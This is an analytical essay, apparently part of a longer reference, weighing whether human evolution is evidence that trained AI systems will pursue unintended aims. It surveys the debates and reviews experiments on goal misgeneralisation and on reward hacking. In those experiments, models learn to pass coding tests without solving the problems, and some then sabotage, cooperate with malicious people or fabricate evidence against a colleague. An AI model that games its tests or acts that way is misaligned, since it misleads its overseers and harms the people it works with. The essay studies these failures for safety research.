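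Hubinger and colleagues had noticed most of this in 2019. Early humans couldn't infer from what they saw and heard that DNA exists, or how their actions affected their fitness. A genome that made them aim at fitness would have had to supply all that knowledge, which would take far more information than a liking for food or a dislike of pain.

Yudkowsky and Soares also accept these facts, which their squirrels illustrate, but they disagree with Pope about what follows for AI. Pope thinks most of the things we want AI systems to care about are easy to form concepts of. People learn early what dogs and lollipops are, and can then come to love them. A system trained on a large part of what people have written would presumably have concepts of honesty and kindness long before anyone tried to make it honest or kind, whereas early humans had no concept of fitness.

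The ambiguity that Yudkowsky and Soares describe is an answer to this. A system that has the concept of helping people also has the concept of pleasing them, and training that rewards both doesn't determine which the system will adopt as its aim. A system may need to have a concept before training can give it the matching aim, but having the concept doesn't make the aim likely. So the two sides could agree about what our ancestors knew and still disagree about what an AI system that has read widely will want.

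### One training run or two

Contraception and sweets both seem to show evolved desires operating outside the environment that shaped them. Those desires served our ancestors' fitness in the old environment but fail to serve fitness in ours. People who make the comparison expect AI systems to go wrong in a similar way when developers train them in one setting and use them in another.

Pope denies that any group of people was trained on the savannah and then released into a modern city. He argues that a brain keeps learning throughout life, from rewards and from its own mistaken predictions, and that people alive today have done all their learning in modern conditions. In his terms, ancient and modern people are two training runs of the same kind of system on different data. It's therefore no surprise that they turned out differently, and the difference doesn't show that people already trained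 in one environment changed when they entered another.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replied to Pope in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He accepted this description for the sake of argument but didn't find it comforting. He argued that if what a person ends up caring about depends so heavily on the data and conditions of a single training run, the same should be true of AI systems, and developers keep training more capable ones on new data with new techniques. Pope replied in a comment that he found this baffling, because a system's aims have to come from its data, its training conditions and the way it learns, and programmers choose all of these.

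Pope's description also fits a taste for detective novels much better than a liking for sweet food. Newborn babies already prefer sweet tastes, before confectionery could have trained them to, so this is an inherited preference in an environment that didn't shape it.

### The sudden jump in ability

Most of Pope's 2023 post is about the other half of the sharp left turn. He describes how, in an ordinary animal species, each generation is born, learns a great deal and dies. Nearly everything it learned is lost, and selection makes a tiny change to the genes of the next generation. (Some animals do learn from their elders, as young songbirds learn their songs from adults, but most species pass on very little this way.) People escaped this cycle by teaching one another, so each generation could start with some of what the last one knew.

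Pope estimates how much difference this made by assuming that a brain makes two small updates per second to what it has learned and that a generation lasts 20 years. That gives about 1.2 billion updates per generation, compared with one for natural selection. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives into the next generation, culture would advance roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes.

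Pope thinks this fully explains the human jump, and that no similar jump is coming in AI. Developers don't let a system learn for billions of steps, delete it and then make one small change to the design. When researchers have tried training in two nested loops, the imbalance between the loops has been far smaller. In one well-known method, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one, and later work got about the same performance with almost no inner-loop computation. He says that to repeat what happened to humans, a developer would have to build a learner whose rewards had nothing to do with human values, give it billions of times more optimising power than the process supervising it, and let it run unsupervised. He compares this to a car company fitting landmines instead of hubcaps, where other companies can learn nothing from the explosions except not to use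 landmines.

Mowshowitz thinks these conditions are much stricter than necessary, because the inner process only has to be better than the outer one at whatever matters, not billions of times better. And if a market-leading company really had fitted landmines to its cars, he would want to know that before trusting other companies to notice obvious dangers.

Mowshowitz also thinks AI development may contain its own version of culture. Pope says progress could speed up sharply if AI systems helped with AI research or gathered new data to train on. Mowshowitz sees these as very like people working out how to teach one another and then writing the lessons. Pope considers the resemblance weak for AI research and moderate for data gathering. He expects the jump to be smaller than the one humans made, and thinks researchers can test for dangers along the way, because early versions of both already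 exist. Mowshowitz doubts that researchers can learn from tests on weaker systems how much stronger ones will behave, since that is the point in dispute.

Pope's title claims that evolution provides *no* evidence. Mowshowitz tests this by imagining that civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and that most people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He says it would be crazy not to let that change our expectations about AI. But if that history would have counted against the prediction, the actual one must count in its favour.

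In his reply, Pope puts the disagreement in terms of probabilities. We can write it as

odds afterwards = odds before × P(human jump, if there is a general tendency) / P(human jump, if there isn't)

where the tendency is for learning processes of many kinds to make sudden jumps. If a human jump would have been almost impossible without such a tendency, then the fact that it happened is very strong evidence for one. Pope thinks that it was almost certain either way, because of how culture works. Both probabilities are then close to one, and the odds stay where they were. If the probability without a general tendency were a half, our history would double the odds.

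Pope reasons in the same way about *m*. He grants that human aims have almost entirely departed from inclusive genetic fitness, but considers this an easily predictable result of selecting genomes that build learners. He calls Mowshowitz's imagined history nearly impossible and says it would contradict almost all of his own ideas about how such processes work. Mowshowitz's logic is sound if the two probabilities differ at all, but Pope argues that they differ too little to matter. Neither can measure the probability of a human jump without a general tendency, because we have only one human history.

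### Whether people are a failure of selection

The arguments so far assume that *m* is present in the source case. Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment*, denies this. He thinks that only the score matters, not what people have in mind when they eat or have sex. By that measure people are an enormous success, since there are about eight billion of us and perhaps a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Cannell puts our score at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape.

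If intelligence usually led creatures to abandon reproduction, he argues, we would expect to find the ruins of earlier species that became clever and died out, such as dinosaurs with cities. We don't. He admits that we couldn't have observed our own extinction, but says that we could have found traces of others. (This is fairly thin evidence if intelligence of our kind has only ever evolved once.)

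Cannell adds that contraception is at least 5,000 years old and hasn't stopped the human population from growing, and that some people care about their descendants for their own sake. Nobles worried about their bloodlines long before anyone knew about genes. If other motives began to fail, genes that encourage concern for descendants would spread.

Several commenters on Cannell's post replied that he is measuring the wrong thing. Selection favours genes that become more common *relative to their rivals*, even if the total population shrinks. Suppose the members of a species reproduce by copying themselves, and carriers of a certain gene always leave 10 per cent more offspring than non-carriers. The gene also makes them foul the water supply, so the whole population shrinks as it spreads. If 1 per cent of the population carries the gene at first, about 99 per cent will carry it after 100 generations,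 even if hardly anyone is left by then. Selection has therefore raised the gene's share of the population, not the population's size. The commenters say that, by this relative measure, people knowingly pass up many chances to spread their genes.

Cannell answers that a gene like this may fail in the long run, because groups without it outlast groups that have it. He also says the exact measure doesn't matter, because the disaster people fear from AI corresponds to a score of zero. For a species, that is extinction, and he says no reasonable measure puts humans anywhere near it. One commenter objected that Cannell was choosing the target after seeing the result. If we can declare whatever a search produces to be its target, no search can miss its target.

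They also disagreed about where birth rates are heading. One commenter noted that women worldwide have 2.3 children on average, above the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable. Many richer countries are below 2.1, which another commenter took to show that people with the most choice have the fewest children. Defenders of Cannell's view reply that groups with more children will gradually replace groups with few.

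Part of this dispute is about the meaning of *m*. Soares means that people don't *aim* at fitness, and Cannell largely accepts that most don't. Cannell means that people haven't done badly *by the standard of* fitness, which his critics can partly accept. The AI equivalent would be a system that greatly increases human welfare without aiming at it. Cannell would consider that the success everyone hopes for. Soares worries about what such a system would do once it had better ways of getting what it really wanted.

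*The Evolution Argument Sucks* rejects the source case for another reason: evolution isn't a person and has no goals for us to depart from. A loss function isn't a person either, and the essay concedes that the argument can be made without goals. In that version, fitness stands in for the loss, and since people don't try to minimise that loss, AI systems won't try to minimise theirs.

Other critics point out that fitness is not a fixed target, because what helps an animal reproduce depends on its rivals and surroundings, which keep changing. Training a system to label pictures does have a fixed target, but developers also train systems by having them compete with one another, and the behaviour that scores well then changes as the opponents improve.

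### Where the two sides stand since 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares still compare AI training to evolution, but their conclusion now depends less on the details of the comparison. In their supplement, they offer the squirrel's shallow drives as one guess about how things could go wrong, and say that any way of growing a very capable AI will probably meet complications of some kind, "including methods that have no direct parallel in biology". Showing that training lacks a particular feature of evolution therefore doesn't refute them. But if their conclusion doesn't depend on any particular resemblance, then evolution is more an illustration than evidence, and most of the support has to come from elsewhere.

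The philosopher Will MacAskill, reviewing the book in 2025, thought evolution a reasonable analogy for introducing newcomers to training, or for showing that in unfamiliar conditions a system may not do what it was trained to do. He thought it a bad guide to how hard the problem is, partly because developers are trying to produce systems with particular aims, whereas evolution involves no such intention. Yudkowsky and Soares don't accept that this puts developers in a much better position. In their view, people who train AI systems play the role of natural selection, not of an engineer, because they reward behaviour without knowing what inside the system produces it.

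In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Byrnes still says that the evolution of humans is not a great analogy for AGI, and he revises it by replacing natural selection with an imaginary designer called Ev. Ev stands for the programmers, and a person's lifetime of learning stands for training. Ev gives people taste receptors and a matching drive, which work well in the world she knows, and an urge to explore their surroundings. She doesn't foresee ice cream and cola, or people who stay indoors all day exploring the world of a video game. The revised analogy drops the resemblance between selection and gradient descent, but it still illustrates how a designer can choose a learner's rewards with care and not foresee what it will come to want.

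*More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a round-up of reviews, reports that he agrees with about 90 per cent of the book and disputes some steps in its reasoning, but thinks there are more than enough other grounds for its conclusions. Others have proposed selective breeding as a closer comparison to AI training than evolution, since breeders, like developers, choose what to reward.

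| Claim | Who makes it | What the other side disputes |
|---|---|---|
| **Resemblances** | | |
| An outer process that depends only on results produces a planner with aims of its own | Hubinger and colleagues | Partly the fact: Byrnes expects people, not a blind search, to design how an AGI learns |
| The product acquires simple drives that went with a high score | Yudkowsky and Soares | The relevance: Pope says early humans could not have acquired an aim of fitness |
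| Aims and score come apart as abilities grow or conditions change | Soares; Yudkowsky and Soares | The fact: Pope says modern people are a new training run, and Cannell says that our score went up |
| People who train AI have the role of natural selection | Yudkowsky and Soares | The fact: MacAskill says developers, unlike evolution, are trying to produce particular aims |
| **Differences** | | |
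| Selection acts on genomes that build learners, while training adjusts the learner | Byrnes; Pope | Mostly the relevance, though some defenders match the parameters with the genome |
| Early humans had no concept of fitness, while AI systems can have concepts of what we want | Pope | The relevance: having the concept doesn't settle which aim the system adopts |
| Before culture, nearly everything a generation learned died with it | Pope | The relevance: Mowshowitz expects AI research by AI systems to have a similar effect |
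| Evolution has no goals | *The Evolution Argument Sucks* | The relevance: the argument needs only a score, which both processes have |
| **The source case itself** | | |
| People are a success of selection, so *m* is absent | Cannell | The fact: his critics measure success by the relative frequency of genes, and ask what people aim at |

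## Weighing the comparison between evolution and AI training

An analogy needs a source case that has the inferred property. So before we count resemblances between evolution and AI training, we should check whether people pursue aims other than the one natural selection favoured. The dispute over Cannell's objection showed that the answer depends on how we define *m*.

### Whether people have the inferred property

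In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define goal misgeneralisation in a way that we can apply to people as well as AI systems. They call a system's behaviour consistent with a goal if the system performs well at that goal in a given setting, whether or not it represents the goal internally or wants it. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system in a new setting has the abilities it would need for the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal.

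Modern people seem to meet the definition. Many couples in rich countries could raise five children, but use their considerable abilities to pursue careers and comfort instead. Cannell could reply that humans are so numerous that they are also performing well at fitness, and the definition sets no threshold for performing well. But his objection doesn't refute *m* if *m* is about what people aim at.

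Adding thousands of other animal species to the source case would do little to strengthen the analogy. They don't aim at fitness either, but none of them has the concept of fitness, and one explanation may cover them all.

People fear that an AI system will have aims its developers didn't want. Evolution can't supply an example of that because it had no intentions. Training can go wrong in two ways, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. In goal misspecification, the score is a poor measure of what the developers want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at being right. In goal misgeneralisation, the system acquires an aim that differs from the score, and this is the only one of the two failures for which evolution is a possible source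 case.

### Counting at three grains

The lists in the next table describe evolution and AI training at three levels of detail, from coarse to fine. They are this reference's own illustration, and someone else would draw up different ones.

One of the moderate agreements, that an outer process edits an inner one, comes from *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. Byrnes's example is a program learning to play Pac-Man. The fine-grained agreements come from *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, which describes them as tenuous. One concerns task vectors, the changes in a network's parameters after extra training on a task. Adding two task vectors to a network often lets it do both tasks, just as an organism with gene variants for two unrelated disorders often has both disorders.

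| Grain | Agreements | Differences | Proportion that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Many small changes; results decide which changes last; a capable product; nobody designs its inner workings | People choose the score in training | 4 of 5, or 0.80 |
| Moderate | An outer process edits an inner one; no step looks ahead; simple drives can raise the score; the product later meets new conditions | Selection edits genomes, not learners; our ancestors had no concept of fitness; most of what a generation learned died with it; developers can inspect the product and change the score | 4 of 8, or 0.50 |
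| Fine | Separate changes often combine; long lulls precede sudden shifts; the product contains smaller searches of its own | Random mutation; a population instead of one network; sexual reproduction; a far smaller store of information; rivals that affect the score; bodies; senses; death; generations of about 20 years | 3 of 12, or 0.25 |

By Mill's rule, the odds that AI training also has *m* are four to one in favour under the coarse description, one to one under the moderate description, and three to one against under the fine description. The coarse description gives the highest odds because it leaves out most of the details in which the two processes differ. It also fits a cook who adjusts a soup every week according to how much of it customers leave, since the cook makes many small changes and lets results decide which ones last, yet nobody worries that the soup might want something.

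The conclusion that a trained system's aims will differ somehow from its score may depend only on the coarse properties that evolution and AI training share. A forecast of what those aims will be, or when they will become apparent, depends on details, where the similarities are few and weak. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the general conclusion than for any specific forecast.

### Which differences are like the moon's missing water

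The moon's lack of water mattered far more than its size because life on earth needs water. To find differences of that kind here, we need some idea of what *m* depends on. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suggest two necessary conditions. The training must be varied enough for the system to acquire robust abilities. There must also be a proxy, something that goes with a high score during training but not in the new setting. They expect a system to learn the proxy if it is simpler than the intended aim or brings more frequent rewards. They use evolution as an illustration. (A good meal takes an hour to reward someone, while grandchildren take decades.)

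Developers can sometimes remove the second condition by training the system on cases where pursuing the proxy doesn't raise the score. Selection could not do this for our ancestors, who never encountered contraceptives. This is probably the difference most like the missing water. But developers have to know which proxies to separate from the score. To stop a chatbot from learning to please people instead of helping them, developers need examples of pleasing answers that don't help, and a judge who can recognise them.

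Pope's point about concepts is also relevant. Our ancestors went wrong because they lacked the relevant concept, so a system that already has the concept of what its developers want could only go wrong in another way. Langosco and colleagues describe one, in which a system learns an easy proxy even though the intended aim is available. Experiments can show whether this happens.

The difference between editing genomes and editing learners seems less important, though Pope would disagree. Gradient descent has much finer control over the product than selection does, which could make *m* less likely. But both processes shape the product's aims only through its behaviour, so finer control doesn't remove the problem that two different aims can lead to the same behaviour.

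Developers can inspect an AI system, which hinders *m* and has no equivalent in evolution. How much this lowers the probability of *m* depends on how well inspection works. Nobody has given a good reason to connect *m* with sexual reproduction, death or the length of a generation, and most of the other fine-grained differences seem equally irrelevant. If we leave them out, the three-to-one odds against *m* disappear. The odds in favour also disappear if we apply the same test to the coarse agreements, since the soup has two of them.

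### Two rival sources

Pope prefers to use the learning a person does within a lifetime, rather than evolution, as the source case. The score is then something like the brain's own signals of pleasure and pain. People learn from these signals, but most come to care about particular friends, places and football clubs rather than the signals themselves, so *m* is present here too. But what people care about is related to their experiences, and parents and teachers have some influence over it. On this comparison, we should expect an AI system's aims to depend heavily on its training data, which developers choose. The comparison is weaker where people have inborn social drives, because training may not produce an equivalent.

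It is unsettled whether human drives are mostly inherited or mostly learned, and the answer partly determines whether evolution or lifetime learning is the better analogy for AI training. If they are mostly inherited, evolution shaped human aims, but if they are mostly learned, it shaped only the learner. Answering a question in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), Byrnes writes that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm. He contrasts this with the school of Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who think learning within a lifetime matters less, and he places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to that school.

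The AI side is just as open to dispute. Some people, including Buckman in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, match the parameters with the genome. He argues that evolution slowly compressed our ancestors' experience into DNA, much as training compresses a vast amount of text. On this view, we should compare training with evolution, and what a chatbot picks up during a conversation with what a person learns in a lifetime.

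Selective breeding is the other rival to the comparison with evolution. Breeders, like developers, can change what they reward when they dislike the result. From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for friendliness to people, and after some decades his colleagues had foxes that wagged their tails and sought human company. Breeding can also have results that nobody wanted. A farmer who keeps only the hens that lay the most eggs in shared cages may be selecting hens that do well by bullying their cage-mates. If AI training is like breeding, we should expect trained systems to do mostly what developers select for, with unwelcome side effects that developers correct when they notice them. The comparison gives little guidance about systems that are cleverer than their developers.

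All three source cases suggest that a trained system won't simply aim at its score. They differ on how far its aims will be from what its trainers hoped for, with evolution suggesting the largest gap and breeding the smallest. Their agreement on the first point is weaker evidence than it seems because the cases aren't independent, since natural selection built the brains of the people, the foxes and the hens.

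### What is still unknown about trained networks

The next step in Mill's rule is to consider how much about the two cases nobody has examined. For AI, the most important unknown is how a network represents its aims, if it has any. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have no established method for attributing goals to such systems. It describes a language model finding its way across a grid. The researchers could decode a rough map of the model's position and the goal's from the model's internal activity, and its moves broadly fitted the map.

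Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for aims more directly. They gave a coding model instructions with two to four steps, such as checking a list for palindromes. They then searched its attention heads, the parts of a network that bring information forward from earlier text, for a signal of what the model was about to do, and found 122 heads that carried one.

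To read the signal, they inserted it into a separate run of the same model and asked which operation was under way. The answer matched the model's next step about 60 per cent of the time when they took the signal from the end of the previous line, and over 90 per cent of the time when they took it from the indentation just before the step. They also moved the signal from the indentation into a program in another language, C++, and the model carried out at least part of the same operation there 96 per cent of the time. (Another language model judged the matches.)

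This is good evidence that a network can hold something like an intention before it acts on it. But these intentions came from the prompt, and Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the prompt to renew them. *m* is about aims that come from training and persist regardless of the prompt. Sen Sharma and colleagues report that their method also gives some information about a misaligned model, one whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions, though they located the heads using coding tasks.

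Even a successful search for an aim inside a model may miss part of it. When Sen Sharma and colleagues cut off nearly all the other heads in the upper layers from the instructions, the 122 heads were enough to preserve most of the model's performance. But the model also kept most of its performance when they cut off the 122 heads instead. Performance fell sharply only when they cut off a larger set of 250. The same information evidently reaches the model's output by several routes.

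*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more pessimistic about finding aims inside a network. The researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then tried and failed to train another program to identify each network's task from its raw parameters. They concluded that goals aren't directly encoded, because very different parameters can produce the same behaviour. This is a fair warning about raw parameters, but sorting points into two groups barely counts as a goal, and Sen Sharma and colleagues had more success by observing a network as it ran.

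A system's failures also may not come from any stable aim. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measures incoherence, which is roughly how much a model's errors vary from one attempt to the next instead of all going the same way. Among related models with up to 32 billion parameters, the larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy exam questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or grew with size. Exam errors are weak evidence about aims, but if the pattern on the hardest questions also held for long real-world tasks, we would have more reason to fear accidents and less to fear the steady pursuit of a wrong aim.

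More observation of the same kind can't settle some of these questions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines goal-environment ambiguity as a situation in which two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training but not outside it, and proves that training in such an environment may result in goal misgeneralisation. A developer could watch a million training examples and have no evidence about which goal the system had acquired.

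The known properties of trained networks are not a fair sample of all their properties. Most of them are facts about behaviour in tests, and researchers choose tests that are easy to score. Developers also train systems to behave well in situations like the ones they test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misalignment behind triggers in the context, so a system may pass the usual tests and fail when the trigger appears. This bias is a reason to move back towards the probability we started with, whether we counted more resemblances or more differences. It is also a reason to run experiments, which are possible on trained networks but were not possible on the moon in Mill's example.

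### Experiments with small systems

The early experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that bring a numerical reward. Langosco and colleagues trained a system to play CoinRun, an arcade game where a character avoids monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the character generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

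A character that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so the number it hits matters. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later version in which the trained system got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference might only mean that the trained system was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also removed the solid wall at the end of the levels. In all 114 cases where the character reached the point where the wall would have stopped it, it kept going right. However, the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates beside the wall. That part and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

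In another game, the system earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were later twice as many keys as chests, the system went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. This is rather like the squirrel's compulsion to hide nuts.

Langosco and colleagues tested whether such a system has an aim or is only repeating movements. In a simple grid, they compared two explanations of its path, one that it came from an agent trying to reach some square and the other that it came from a fixed set of responses with no goal. When the system went reliably to the square where the goal used to be, the agent explanation had a probability of over 0.999. When it had only memorised a route and got stuck after its starting point changed, that probability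 was about 0.07. They note that this calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments.

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind found similar failures in other kinds of system. In one experiment, a character had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert who knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner who always chose a wrong order, the character kept following and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe the penalties. In another experiment, they showed a language model ten examples of arithmetic with two unknown quantities, where it had to ask for each value before answering. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still asked "What's 6?"

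These results show that a system can learn the wrong aim even when it is scored correctly and could have learned the right one. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a version of this in a language model trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A. The model learned to prefer that position instead of the correct answer, though nothing in its training data was false.

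But the researchers mostly built these environments to be ambiguous, and small changes can remove the ambiguity. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels, the character became much better at pursuing it. Shah and colleagues' system kept collecting shields after destroying all the monsters because they had trained it on 25-step episodes, which nearly always contained monsters. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training methods that focus on levels where the system falls furthest short of the best possible play, so the designer needn't know in advance which levels will expose a proxy. Evolution had no such remedy, which supports treating varied training as a difference that matters.

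### Experiments on learning to cheat

The strongest recent experiments train a model on a faulty score. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They let a model learn reward hacking, which here means exploiting flaws in coding tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the model then misbehaved in unrelated tests, including by committing sabotage and cooperating with malicious people.

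A system that cheats on its tests scores very well, so it is doing what its training selected for. Reward hacking therefore comes from a flaw in the score and is not itself an example of *m*. The wider misbehaviour is closer to *m*, because no coding score rewarded it.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four freely available models. In one version, they described the possible hacks in the prompt and asked the models not to use them. In another, they first trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles and papers describing the hacks. They then gave the models six tests of wider misbehaviour. In one test, a model working as a trading assistant could gain influence by fabricating evidence against a colleague.

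The models learned to hack fairly reliably, except that two of the four failed to when they had only the documents. The wider misbehaviour was uneven. On average across the six tests, the worst models misbehaved 4 to 6 per cent of the time after prompts, and the four runs that learned to hack after documents misbehaved 6 to 13 per cent of the time. One small model framed its colleague in 65 per cent of trials but misbehaved in only 4 per cent on another test. Some models had already become worse after reading the documents, before any training on the coding tasks.

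Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer effect with Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. It learned to cheat almost every time, and as it learned, its score for wider misalignment rose. There was no such rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

They then repeated the training with a prompt that described hacking as acceptable in this case, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment stayed close to that of models that had never cheated. The same behaviour earned the same rewards and had different effects on the model, depending on how the prompt described it. Nothing like this happened in evolution, since selection couldn't explain to anyone what a trait was for. It suggests that Pope was right to treat a system's concepts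 as important. It also supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that the score alone doesn't determine the aims. (Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in their models.)

Jose and Stastny next tried to produce the same protection in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to describe hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than in runs without the documents. The four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the four highest scores would all come from the runs with documents only once in 126 times. Developers can therefore influence what a system learns from a reward but make it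 more misaligned, without detecting the problem through tests of its stated beliefs.

The best evidence against the worry is Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on a wide range of flawed coding tasks without telling them about the hacks. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first. Both also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks. But they scored close to zero on the six tests from Anthropic's study, except that Kimi sometimes failed one, as it had before the training. No wider misalignment appeared even when the researchers added a prompt that called hacking a sign of a broken model and kept rewarding the hacking.

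| Study | Models | Cheating | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 (two sizes), GPT-OSS (two sizes) | Learned by all four after prompts, and by two after documents alone | Inconsistent, with averages up to about 13 per cent after documents |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Almost every time | Clear, but absent with inoculation prompts |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS-120b | Reliable, and partly extended to new tasks | Essentially none |

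Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks, not a new character. They showed that training on examples of insecure code can make both models broadly misaligned, so the models aren't immune. One possible explanation is that invented documents lead a model to treat hacking as a single trait that goes with a bad character. Another is that Yudelson and Ivanov's training was too short, or too narrow because nearly all of it was about software.

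Other studies also found that cheating itself can spread. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that it extends to unseen domains, even in otherwise weak models. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, after training on some exploits, GPT-OSS models used unfamiliar ones more often whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models did so only when asked. So the result depends on the model as well as the reward, which is a reason not to expect one answer for all AI systems.

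### Whether we still need the analogy

For present systems, these experiments make the comparison with evolution largely unnecessary. They show that training can produce aims that nobody intended, and they identify some of the conditions, such as a proxy that always coincides with the score during training. We don't yet know how often this happens in commercial systems, but we would learn more about that by testing more models than by studying animals.

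To predict how systems far more capable than any we have tested will behave, we have to argue by analogy again, this time from present systems. These are a much closer source than evolution, because future systems may well be trained by the same method, on human text, by developers who test the results. The main known difference is ability. Soares argues that ability is what makes a system's aims diverge from the score it was trained on, so we can't dismiss this difference as irrelevant.

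The experiments don't yet show a trend that we could extend to stronger systems. In Golechha and colleagues' study, some of the smallest models had the highest rates of wider misbehaviour, but the models also differed in design and earlier training. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that their models failed to acquire a general drive for reward partly because the models weren't capable enough. If so, the absence of misalignment in their tests is less reassuring about stronger systems.

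Evolution has one advantage over present AI systems as a source of evidence, because it includes a large increase in ability and we can see what followed. But it is a single history, and Pope's explanation of it may not apply to AI. I doubt evolution deserves much weight beside even modest experimental evidence about how aims change as models improve.

The comparison can still suggest which experiments to try. Researchers could train a series of models that differ only in ability, on tasks where a proxy and the intended aim always go together. They could then give each model an equivalent of contraception, a tool that obtains the proxy without achieving the intended aim, and see whether the more capable models use it more. A consistent pattern would support a prediction about the next model in the series, but would be weaker evidence about a model far beyond it.
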